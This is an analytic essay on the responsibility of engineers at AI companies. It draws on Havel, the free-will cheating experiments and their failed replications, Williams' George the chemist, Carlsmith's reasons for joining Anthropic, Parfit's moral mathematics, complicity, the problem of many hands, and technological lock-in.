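Havel's greengrocer can take down his sign, so his choice is real, but he can't choose whether the government falls. Havel thought the greengrocer's refusal mattered anyway, because the system depended on everyone keeping up appearances, and one person who stopped showed the others that it was possible. Havel himself spent almost four years in prison without knowing whether the government would fall. It fell in 1989, and he became president. That is weak evidence for his theory, since the Soviet Union had also stopped propping up its allies, and only about 1,900 people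 had signed Charter 77 by then.

An AI engineer in a free country risks much less than the greengrocer did, but her choice may be less clear. A dissident can refuse by no longer telling a lie, which he can do at any time, whereas the engineer may have to work out which of several honest courses would make the system safer.

### What can go wrong with the advice

An obvious complaint is that acting as if one has a power doesn't give one the power. That is true, but people often don't know how much power they have, and someone who wrongly assumes that she has none will never use it. Suppose an engineer could write an objection that would take up $2,000 worth of people's time, and that it would prevent $10 million of damage if it worked. She should write it if the chance that it works is more than

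2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0002

She would have to be 99.98% sure that objecting was futile before keeping quiet made sense. If she expected to lose her job over it, a loss of $500,000, objecting would make sense only if it had more than a 5% chance of working. This calculation assumes that objecting can't make things worse, and it is as easy to abuse as Weber's ethic of responsibility.

An engineer who thinks her company will ignore her can act as if it might listen without deceiving herself. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing something from accepting it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept her client's story for the purposes of the trial and build a good case on it while privately doubting it. An engineer can likewise prepare her objection as carefully as if the decision were still open and keep an honest estimate of her chances. But people tend to come to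 believe what they act on every day, and an engineer whose colleagues all share her hopes may have nobody to remind her of the other side, as a judge and an opposing lawyer do in a trial.

More worryingly, companies and governments can use the advice to act as if one has a choice to shift their own guilt onto individuals. In the 2000s the oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, and critics have said ever since that it drew attention away from what BP sold. An AI company could similarly tell every engineer that safety is her personal responsibility while its executives set launch dates that leave no time for tests.

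Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) separates guilt for what a person did from a responsibility to help change a harmful process that she takes part in. Everyone involved shares that responsibility, though those with more power bear more of it, and people can usually carry it out only by acting together. An engineer who treats her choices as open can therefore ask the reasons for the launch date and join her colleagues in trying to change it. This doesn't reduce the executives' blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

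The advice may do the most damage when it keeps people in a harmful project. Someone who keeps telling herself that she can still make a difference always has a reason to stay. Hannah Arendt described the same habit in her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. After the war, Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis claimed that they had stayed to prevent something worse. They said that they had accepted responsibility, while those who withdrew had only saved their own souls. Arendt replied that people who choose a lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil.

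A defender can point out that leaving is also a choice, and that someone who treats her choices as open must include this one. That is correct, but it doesn't help much unless she checks whether she has the influence she thinks she has. She could write down what she expects to change by staying, and by when, and show it to a friend who doesn't work there. If the date passes and nothing has changed, she should count that as evidence that she has less influence than she expected, even if she has thought of a new reason to stay.

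### Experiments on belief in free will

James's idea that belief changes conduct is partly a prediction, and Vohs and Schooler (2008) tested a version of it in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. They had 30 students each read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, one calling free will an illusion and the other discussing consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads at a computer. The researchers told them that because of a fault the answer to each sum would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had. Students who had read that free will is an illusion cheated by letting the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

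This result was weaker than it looked. The paper's averages and spreads imply a t statistic of about 2.4 for two groups of 15, not the 3.04 it reports, though chance alone would still produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. Doing nothing also counted as cheating, so the passage might have made the students passive rather than dishonest.

Vohs and Schooler saw that problem and ran another experiment, with 119 usable participants in five groups. The determinism group spent a minute on each of 15 statements, such as the claim that people are "biological computers", and then worked on 15 test questions for a dollar per correct answer. They marked and shredded their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. They took more money than people who had read statements in favour of free will or about sugar cane, and more than two groups whose answers the researchers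 marked. But the researchers knew only the total taken in each session of two to five people, so one or two cheats per session could have produced the result. In a version of the article with corrected statistics, the overall comparison of the five groups has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison of the determinism group with the other four is still well below that threshold.

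Other psychologists could not reproduce the effect. Zwaan (2013) repeated the Crick experiment online with about 150 Americans and found no effect. An earlier failure might have been due to a difficult text and an unreliable questionnaire, so Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, improved both. Among their 621 participants, the passages changed neither belief in free will nor cheating. The difference in cheating was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. The original difference was 0.88 standard deviations, four times the top of that range.

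The most informative of the failed replications is the last of five studies in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020), because it did change what people believed. The first three studies did not reduce belief in free will at all, so they could not show what such a change would do. In the fifth, with 982 people, reading determinist statements lowered agreement with "I have free will" by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Those who read the statements then claimed to have answered 9.9 out of 15 questions correctly, compared with 10.1 in the control group, so if anything they cheated slightly less. But Nadelhoffer and colleagues did not mark any group's answers themselves, so nobody knows how much either group cheated.

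*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), co-authored by Schooler, who ran the original study, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts, statements and videos against free will reduced belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They also seemed to increase antisocial behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations, but this came mostly from small studies, while large ones tended to find no effect. When small studies report bigger effects than large ones, a likely reason is that researchers published the small studies that found an effect and left the rest unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect on antisocial behaviour to zero.

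Only eight of the experiments measured cheating. Their average effect was 0.39, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.91. Corrections are unreliable with so few studies, and Genschow and colleagues report that another of their tests found no clear evidence for or against an effect on behaviour. A small effect may exist, but there is no longer good reason to think that reading a few pages about determinism makes people dishonest.

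None of these experiments tested the belief that matters most for the advice, which is a person's belief in her own influence. They changed what people thought about free will in general, usually only slightly, and the change tended to fade before the session ended. An engineer who doubts that her objection will achieve anything may still believe firmly in free will. Belief in one's own influence is closer to what psychologists call self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out a particular task, which Genschow and colleagues treat as separate from belief in free will.

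There is somewhat better evidence that beliefs about one's own efforts affect how hard one tries. Vohs and Schooler mention an experiment by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck (1998), who gave ten-year-olds an easy task and then one that was too hard. Children told they had succeeded through intelligence put less effort into the next task than children told they had succeeded through hard work. David Yeager and colleagues (2019) later gave about 12,000 American pupils either a short online lesson on how people can develop their intellectual abilities or a control lesson. Lower-achieving pupils who took the lesson on ability later got grades about a tenth of a point higher than those who took the control lesson. The effect was small, and it concerns children who could do better by working harder. Encouraging an engineer to keep objecting would do less good if her managers had stopped reading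 her objections.

### Taking responsibility when nobody can assign it

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system kills someone and nobody seems to be responsible. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze attributes such gaps partly to the causal distance between designers and what their systems eventually do, and partly to the size of the teams, which dilutes each person's agency. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that such a gap need not be a problem.

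Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel propose in *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) that people should take responsibility for such outcomes even when others can't hold them responsible. This resembles acting as if one has a choice, but it concerns outcomes that have already happened. A person accepts that she should answer for an outcome, although nobody could show that she deserved blame for it.

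Philosophers have defended this idea outside debates about AI. Susan Wolf argued in 2001 that it is a virtue to accept more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than anyone could strictly demand. The virtue has no name, but she compares it to generosity. David Enoch added in 2012 that people can have a duty to take responsibility for things they are not responsible for, such as what their children or country did. A father whose child breaks a neighbour's window isn't to blame, but he behaves badly if he says it has nothing to do with him.

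Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did under her command. But volunteering for blame doesn't make someone deserve it, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent man guilty. Kiener, who thinks people can be answerable without being at fault, argued in 2022 that they can take on answerability, which is far more plausible. A chief executive who promises to answer the victims' questions and see that the company puts things right has given them something of value, whether or not she did anything wrong.

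The weakness of a voluntary system is that the people with the most to answer for may not volunteer. A conscientious tester may come forward while the executive who cut her budget stays silent, and the company will probably be happy to let her take responsibility.

When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong (2025) would instead assign responsibility primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something earlier that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit from it personally. A company that sells an AI agent able to act without supervision, because customers will pay more for it, meets both conditions, while the tester meets neither. This rule fits most commercial AI well, but it excuses anyone who gave up control for unselfish reasons. A charity that released a powerful model for free, hoping to help poor countries, could leave people just as exposed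 to harm as a company would.

The two approaches can work together. Rules like Gong's determine whom victims can pursue, and Conradie and Nagel's proposal applies to decent people whom those rules don't cover. In either case, the person needs some power to do what responsibility involves, such as explaining what happened, compensating the victims or changing the system. An engineer who has left the company and signed away her right to discuss its work can sincerely take responsibility for an accident and still be unable to do any of these things.

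### What the claim takes for granted

The philosophical arguments establish that someone who is deciding what to do can't excuse herself by predicting what she will do. Her duties apply to that decision, and she has to make it whether or not determinism is true. This matters because people who say "I have no choice" very often do have alternatives, but unpleasant ones.

But all of this assumes that she has alternatives and that what she does depends on what she decides. If a manager can approve the release without her, her only choice may be whether to sign the form. She can't learn from these arguments whether refusing to sign would protect anyone.

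## Does a refusal or a contribution matter if others would act anyway?

Whether an engineer's refusal protects anyone depends heavily on her replaceability, or how much of the same work someone else would do if she didn't. People excuse taking part in harmful projects by saying that someone else would take their place. They could equally use this argument to excuse not contributing to good projects.

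### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife's work to support the family strains them and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who would push the research along faster.

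Williams thought that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, implied that George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and weapons development would be slower.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, simplifies the case by supposing that the other man would do equivalent research. George's work might then have a large effect on the world, but his decision to take the job has none, because the same work would happen without him. If the other man might also refuse, George's acceptance makes the research a little more likely. Venkatesh adds that the family's need for money, or the chance that some other chemist would do more dangerous work, could still offset this.

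In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), Jonathan Glover accepted that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but he thought people are too quick to conclude that an act makes none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, describes what he called a size illusion. Someone sees that her gift won't end a famine and concludes that it won't matter to anyone, even though it might save a life.

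### What a refusal removes

Suppose an engineer turns down a job at a frontier developer. There is a 90% chance that the company fills the post, and whoever it hires would be 80% as productive as she would have been. On average, her refusal removes

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

or 28% of what she would have contributed. It is mostly true that someone else will do the work, but more than a quarter of it doesn't get done.

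Delay raises the figure. If she would have stayed for two years and the company needs three months to find a replacement, he works for only 21 of the 24 months, and her refusal removes 37%. The effect also depends on what the replacement was doing before. If he comes from a rival developer, the rival now has a post to fill, so AI companies as a group lose more than the first company does. If he was writing software for hospitals, some of the loss falls on the hospitals. A refusal may also lead other people to refuse, as the engineers who resigned over Project Maven, Google's military contract, presumably hoped. That effect is the hardest to estimate, and could be larger than all the others or zero.

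None of this tells her whether to refuse. Joining adds the same 28% that refusing removes, which is a reason to join if the work is good and to stay away if it's harmful. Many jobs do both. Say that this one does 100 units of harm a year by making dangerous models more capable, and 60 units of good through careful testing. Her replacement would do 80% as much of the harmful work but finds testing dull, and would do only 20% as much of that. By joining, she adds

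harm: 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 28

good: 60 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 49.2

The world is 21.2 units better off if she takes the job, even though it does more harm than good. But if her replacement would also do 80% as much testing, she adds only 16.8 units of good, and joining makes the world 11.2 units worse off. The answer depends on a guess about what her replacement would do, whereas George was told about the other candidate.

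People who guess how replaceable they are can easily choose the answer that suits them. An engineer may believe that anyone could replace her when she makes models more capable, but that nobody could when she makes them safer. She could be right if the company has a hundred applicants for the first kind of work and three for the second, but she ought to find out. Her estimate also leaves out what she would do with her time if she refused, which could matter more than whether she is replaceable. A company that says its rivals will build the same model anyway is also estimating how replaceable it is, but it has far fewer possible replacements.

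### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to make such an estimate about himself. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes that character. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

When Carlsmith announced that he was taking a job at Anthropic, he estimated that the technology built by companies like it had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's whole future, and he thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in this. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its medical and economic benefits did not yet justify the danger. The only viable justification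 he could see for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help and that he was especially well suited to the work, which implies that a replacement would have done it less well. He also believed that Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, since a company at the frontier can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds and support regulation. He was less sure of this net benefit than he wanted to be. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he noted that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

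Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on whether the company was good overall. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever it does, but her own work may prevent more harm than she adds this way. In the invented job, testing is the work that counteracts the harm.

One reader answered that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to defend a job he knew was wrong. The reader thought Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about which considerations were stronger. Carlsmith had discussed working from outside. He supports restraint, but he thinks somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside the companies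 can promote restraint too. But he chose not to explain how he had compared his own alternatives, so readers couldn't check that comparison, which he said caused much of his uncertainty.

Other critics raised a financial conflict of interest, which Carlsmith conceded. A person who helps decide how Claude should behave may one day have to argue that a model is unsafe, and if he owns shares in Anthropic, winning the argument could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith planned to keep thinking about the problem but accept the shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and helping his family. An Anthropic employee who owned shares wrote that their value had hardly ever come to mind during arguments for costly safety measures. Someone fairly replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

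Carlsmith would find it hard to answer the charge of rationalisation by examining his own reasons, because they would seem convincing even if he had fooled himself. In his favour, he has said publicly what would make him leave, such as finding that the job kept him from writing what he wanted to write, or that he could do better work elsewhere. But these conditions are loose, and he judges for himself whether they are met.

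### Mistakes in moral mathematics

Signing a petition is a smaller act than taking a job, and it can seem pointless even when nobody would sign in your place. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who dismiss small acts often get the arithmetic wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics.

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Parfit imagined 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people can lift them out, and five are available. If you are one of the four, your equal share of the rescue is 25 lives. But suppose you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, and the fifth person would take your place at the mine. You should go, because 110 people would then live instead of 100. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, makes the general point that a person's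 share of a total has no particular connection to what her own act changed. An engineer makes the same mistake if she measures her own effect by dividing her company's achievements or risks by the number of its staff.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to judge each act only on its own. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, as when two strangers shoot the mayor at the same moment.

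His other three mistakes were to ignore small chances, small effects and effects too small for anyone to perceive. He illustrated the first with engineers who disregard any one-in-a-million risk. Suppose a country has 20 reactors with 1,000 parts each, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance every day of failing and causing a catastrophe. The country should expect a catastrophe about every 50 days. Similarly, a model that gives deadly advice once in a million conversations will give it several times a day if it holds several million conversations a day.

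Glover had used a story about beans to argue that tiny effects matter. A hundred villagers are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans when 100 bandits arrive, and every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all lose their lunch. Glover held each bandit responsible for a whole lunch, since each has taken 100 beans. Dividing the total makes more sense here than it does with the miners, because each bandit removes 100 beans and there is no equivalent of the fifth rescuer to replace them.

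### Thresholds

In other cases most acts do nothing and one act does a great deal. Kagan supposes that a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the farm, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of being the one who triggers the order, and the order is for 25 birds:

1/25 × 25 = 1

So a customer should expect to cause the suffering of one more chicken, just as if the butcher replaced each bird separately. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken, as Kagan assumes, she shouldn't buy it.

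Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that customers often know more than this. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to be burned for almost nothing. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would have a large effect, but a customer who knows the sales record can be nearly certain that her purchase won't cross it. Budolfson thinks the meat trade also has enough waste and slack at each stage to absorb one shopper's choices.

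A petition shows how much depends on what people know. Suppose that a company employs 1,000 engineers and its board has promised to delay a release if 501 of them ask for it. One engineer's signature is decisive only if exactly 500 of the other 999 sign. If each of them signs with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

C(999, 500) × p^500 × (1 − p)^499

where C(999, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 people out of 999. When p is 0.5, the chance is about 2.5%. When p is 0.4, it is about 3 in 100 billion. If the delay would prevent $10 million of damage, her signature is worth about $250,000 in the first case and a small fraction of a cent in the second.

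The engineer doesn't know p, so this result supports Budolfson less than it seems to. If she thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, her chance of being decisive would be exactly 1 in 1,000, as Kagan's reasoning gives. If she thought p equally likely to be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, her chance would be about 1 in 200. To get the tiny figure, she has to be very confident that p is close to 0.4. A business owner with years of steady sales can be that confident, but an engineer can hardly be so about the first petition her colleagues have ever seen.

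The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers Budolfson differently. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), he asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to exceed the slack in the system. If too few people are willing to act, the group has no more reason to act than each member has alone, so the individual calculation isn't misleading. This is correct about a hopeless campaign, but groups can grow. An organiser who persuaded enough colleagues to raise p from 0.4 to 0.5 would raise the petition's chance of success from almost nothing to about 49%. An early signature may have a smaller effect of the same kind, if others see it and feel safer about adding theirs. Glover called this kind of effect a spiral. A political party that loses supporters looks less worth supporting and then loses more, so a vote for a losing party can matter even though it doesn't affect who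 wins.

### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky denies that there must always be a threshold. She uses a case of Parfit's in which 10,000 men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and 10,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives every man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little for anyone to feel. Kagan and others reply that if no pint ever made a difference, all the pints together couldn't relieve anyone. This argument is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Nefsky answers that the paradox is a problem for everyone, and her opponents can't use it as a proof.

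Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. A causal contribution doesn't help if it is superfluous. On her account, roughly, pouring in a pint of water for the thirsty men can help as long as they might otherwise stay thirsty partly because too few people poured. Another pint no longer helps once the men have all the water they could drink.

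By this test, signing the petition could help even when p is 0.4, because the petition may well fail for lack of signatures. George's refusal might help too, if enough chemists could refuse to make hiring difficult for the laboratory. It could not help if the laboratory had an endless supply of willing candidates.

James Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason we have to act when we can't make a difference must be a different one. Her account also has trouble with priorities. Suppose an engineer has one free evening to spend on either a petition that is nearly sure to fail or one that has an even chance. Other things being equal, she should choose the second. Expected value explains why, but the mere possibility of helping doesn't. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that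 Nefsky is sceptical of expected value because it relies on either a very small chance or a very small difference. But a very small chance can still have some value, as the first petition shows. An engineer who can't estimate her chances at all may find Nefsky's idea a reasonable way to think about them.

### Complicity

People can also have reasons to refuse that don't depend on changing the result. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference they made. He discussed the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and many dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning. If each airman were accountable only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be accountable for the destruction of Dresden. By Kutz's standard, an engineer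 who helps to build a recklessly dangerous model is accountable for it even if 50 people were waiting to take her job.

The main objection is that if someone's part was superfluous, it's unclear why the victims, or anyone else, should care whether she took part. *Participation and Superfluity* (Wieland and van Oeveren, 2020) discusses this problem for shoppers who boycott sweatshop goods to avoid complicity, though the boycott does the workers no good. Budolfson argues that a purchase doesn't support factory farms if it makes no difference to their income, which challenges the common claim that shoppers are complicit because their money supports the farms. The objection is weaker in the case of an engineer, because the company's product contains code she wrote, and she can't describe how it came to exist without mentioning herself. Kutz's view is harder to apply to someone who joins a project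 intending to slow it down, because she does part of the work without sharing the aim.

The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the wrong is, how much the person contributed to it, how freely and knowingly she did so, and whether she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. One of their cases is the refugee camps that formed outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Aid agencies fed and treated huge numbers of people, while some of the genocide's organisers ran the camps and took supplies. Some agencies left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an act but that other things can outweigh it, so a doctor might be right to stay and still have something to regret.

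This describes the position of a safety researcher at a reckless company better than Kutz does. But it brings back the question of what others would have done, which the idea of complicity was supposed to avoid. To know whether the good she does outweighs her complicity, the doctor has to know how many of her patients another agency would have treated if she had gone home.

### Integrity

Williams himself objected that utilitarianism has no room for the idea that a person is specially responsible for his own acts, rather than for other people's. In his other example, a captain about to have 20 captives shot offers to free 19 if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will kill all 20. A utilitarian holds Jim responsible for 20 deaths if he refuses, since he could have prevented most of them. Williams accepted that the deaths would be an outcome of the refusal in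 some sense, but denied that Jim would have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The same is true of a manager who says that an engineer's refusal has forced him to hire somebody careless.

George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect him to abandon it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce a better outcome.

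The usual reply is that George's refusal is self-indulgent, because he keeps his conscience clear while the weapons get built faster. Williams answered that this charge treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling he should put up with, when to George it is a judgement that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. This is a good defence against the charge, but it doesn't show that George is right, and integrity seems a poor reason to refuse when the stakes are as high as they are for Jim. Williams himself accepted that Jim might have to shoot, and doubted only that this was obvious.

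Glover called the wish to avoid taking part in wrongdoing the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might rule the world, "but not through me". He thought such refusals "help to create a climate where social pressures are less" and where people show less reverence for the powerful. If so, integrity is valuable partly because of its effects, though Williams would not have been satisfied with that defence of it.

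### What if everyone did that?

An engineer who can't stop a project alone might still ask what would happen if every engineer behaved as she does. If all of them refused to build dangerous models, nobody would build any. Rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everybody followed them, gives her a similar reason to refuse.

Glover objected that when an engineer asks "what if everyone did that?", the answer depends on how she describes her act. She could call it working on AI, or working on AI at a company that would otherwise hire someone less careful, and she may get a different answer each time. The answer also depends on who counts as "everyone". Dangerous models would disappear if every engineer refused, but if only the cautious ones did, the companies would keep building them with whoever was left. Asking what would happen if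 everyone agreed is unreliable when she knows that many people won't. Carlsmith makes a related point about the race between AI companies. He considers the idea that a company should follow the policy it wants every competitor to follow, and replies that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does.

The question is still useful for spotting when people make an exception of themselves. For example, an engineer might want her colleagues to report faults but keep quiet about one she found because she thinks a single report won't matter. She can't easily justify holding herself to a different standard.

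### Many hands

Suppose a company sells a model that checks prescriptions for pharmacies. An engineer finds that it sometimes misreads doses for children and writes a four-page report, which her manager reduces to one line in a summary. The head of safety recommends two more weeks of tests without mentioning the risk to children, and the chief executive keeps the release date because a large customer is waiting. A child dies as a result. All four people contributed to the death, though none of them both understood the fault and had the power to stop the release.

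The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He rejected both blaming the person at the top, who may not have known what was happening, and blaming the whole organisation, which makes it hard to criticise anyone in particular. Thompson wanted to judge each official separately, by asking whether she had contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. He was unimpressed by officials who said that somebody else would have done the same in their place. He was also suspicious of leaders who announce that they take full responsibility, because this often ends questions about what they did.

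Authority should count most in dividing responsibility for the child's death. The chief executive could have delayed the release with one decision, and she set the date that made everyone hurry. The engineer had no power over the date, so it would be wrong to blame her for it.

Knowledge matters too, but the chief executive can't excuse herself just by saying nobody told her about the children. If she had shouted at the last person who brought bad news, or had never asked what the extra tests were for, she was partly responsible for her own ignorance. The manager is more to blame than his rank suggests, because he had read the full report and, by cutting it to one line, took away other people's chance to act on it. The head of safety could have asked to see the four pages.

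The remaining considerations are what each person could have done and what they would have lost by doing it. The engineer could write clearly, send the report to the head of safety as well as her manager, and refuse to sign a statement that the model was ready. These are modest demands, and she would deserve blame for not meeting them. Going over everyone's head is a lot to ask of someone who could lose her job and her right to stay in the country, and less to ask of a senior colleague with savings. But the more serious and certain the danger, the more it is fair to ask. Once she has told the people who can act, most of the duty to prevent the harm is theirs, though she may have to speak again if they do nothing.

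The belief that someone else will act can also cause a disaster that nobody would have caused alone. Say that five reviewers check a model independently and each has a 60% chance of catching a fault. All five miss it about 1% of the time:

0.4^5 ≈ 0.01

If each reviewer relaxes because four others are checking, and his chance of catching the fault falls to 20%, they all miss it about 33% of the time:

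0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

One careful reviewer working alone would miss it 40% of the time, so the company is paying five people for little more safety than it could get from one. Each reviewer is to blame for his own carelessness, but only the executives can make one reviewer responsible for making sure that somebody has read the whole report, and give him the authority to delay the release until then.

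## Which engineering decisions have lasting effects on AI systems?

A fault that engineers fix in one version of a model may return in the next. Other engineering decisions last long after the people who made them have left, because reversing them has become too expensive. Economists call this lock-in and have simple models of how it happens.

### How early choices settle later ones

The simplest version of the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

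At any point, the expected final share of red is the same as the current share. The urn holds n + 2 balls after the nth draw, so drawing red instead of black changes the expected final share by

1 / (n + 2)

The two possible results of the first draw give shares of red balls that differ by one third, because the urn then has either two red balls out of three or one. For the hundredth draw, the difference is 1/102. The first draw therefore has 34 times as much influence as the hundredth, though the two are equally random.

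In this urn, later draws always have some influence, and neither colour drives out the other. Arthur (1989) described a stronger effect in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A buyer who prefers B will therefore choose A if A is far enough ahead.

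Suppose that each buyer's natural preference is worth as much to her as 4.5 extra users. While the lead is smaller than five, everyone follows her own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A leads by five, even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everybody after them. If A's current lead is x, the chance that A wins is

(x + 5) / 10

Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and a first buyer who prefers A raises A's chance to 60%. On average, one technology has won after only 25 people have bought. Millions may buy later, but their preferences don't change the outcome. If A gets 1,000 users ahead, anyone who wants to revive B has to offer each new buyer a benefit roughly equal to that of 1,000 extra users.

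When technologies compete, the winner may not be the better one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive before anyone has decided which side of the road to drive on. A dog running into the road at the right moment might permanently settle which side everyone uses.

Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies or set their prices, and that buyers never switched. AI companies own their models and can cut prices to win customers back, and many customers can switch models by changing a few lines of code. Lock-in is therefore more likely in things many people build on, such as file formats and shared tools, than in any particular model.

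### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the best-known story of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 in the United States, and rival keyboards soon appeared. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard most offices had, and offices wanted the one most typists knew. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so in the 1890s manufacturers settled on Sholes's layout, QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the need for it.

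David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's keyboard gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, explained that the Navy had measured the two groups' progress differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak's keyboard, and that Dvorak himself apparently ran the experiment. In a later government test, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than typists who got extra training on QWERTY.

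That test is good evidence against retraining people who already type, but it doesn't show which keyboard a beginner should learn. Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) defends Sholes's design on different grounds. It reports that typing a book by Mark Twain would have made neighbouring arms strike one after another 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout, so QWERTY was an excellent design for a machine that jammed. In a 2009 laboratory experiment described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of markets getting stuck with an inferior product.

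The critics are probably right that QWERTY is not much worse than the alternatives. If so, people may keep it because they have no reason to change. David had also said from the start that one example could not show how common lock-in is. Still, keyboards that cannot jam use a layout designed to stop the typewriters of the 1870s from jamming. A quick fix that an engineer adds to a widely used AI tool may also remain after the problem has gone.

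### Collingridge's dilemma

People often miss the period when a technology is easy to change, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While the technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. Similarly, the first draw from the urn has the most influence, but the person making it has no earlier draws to learn from.

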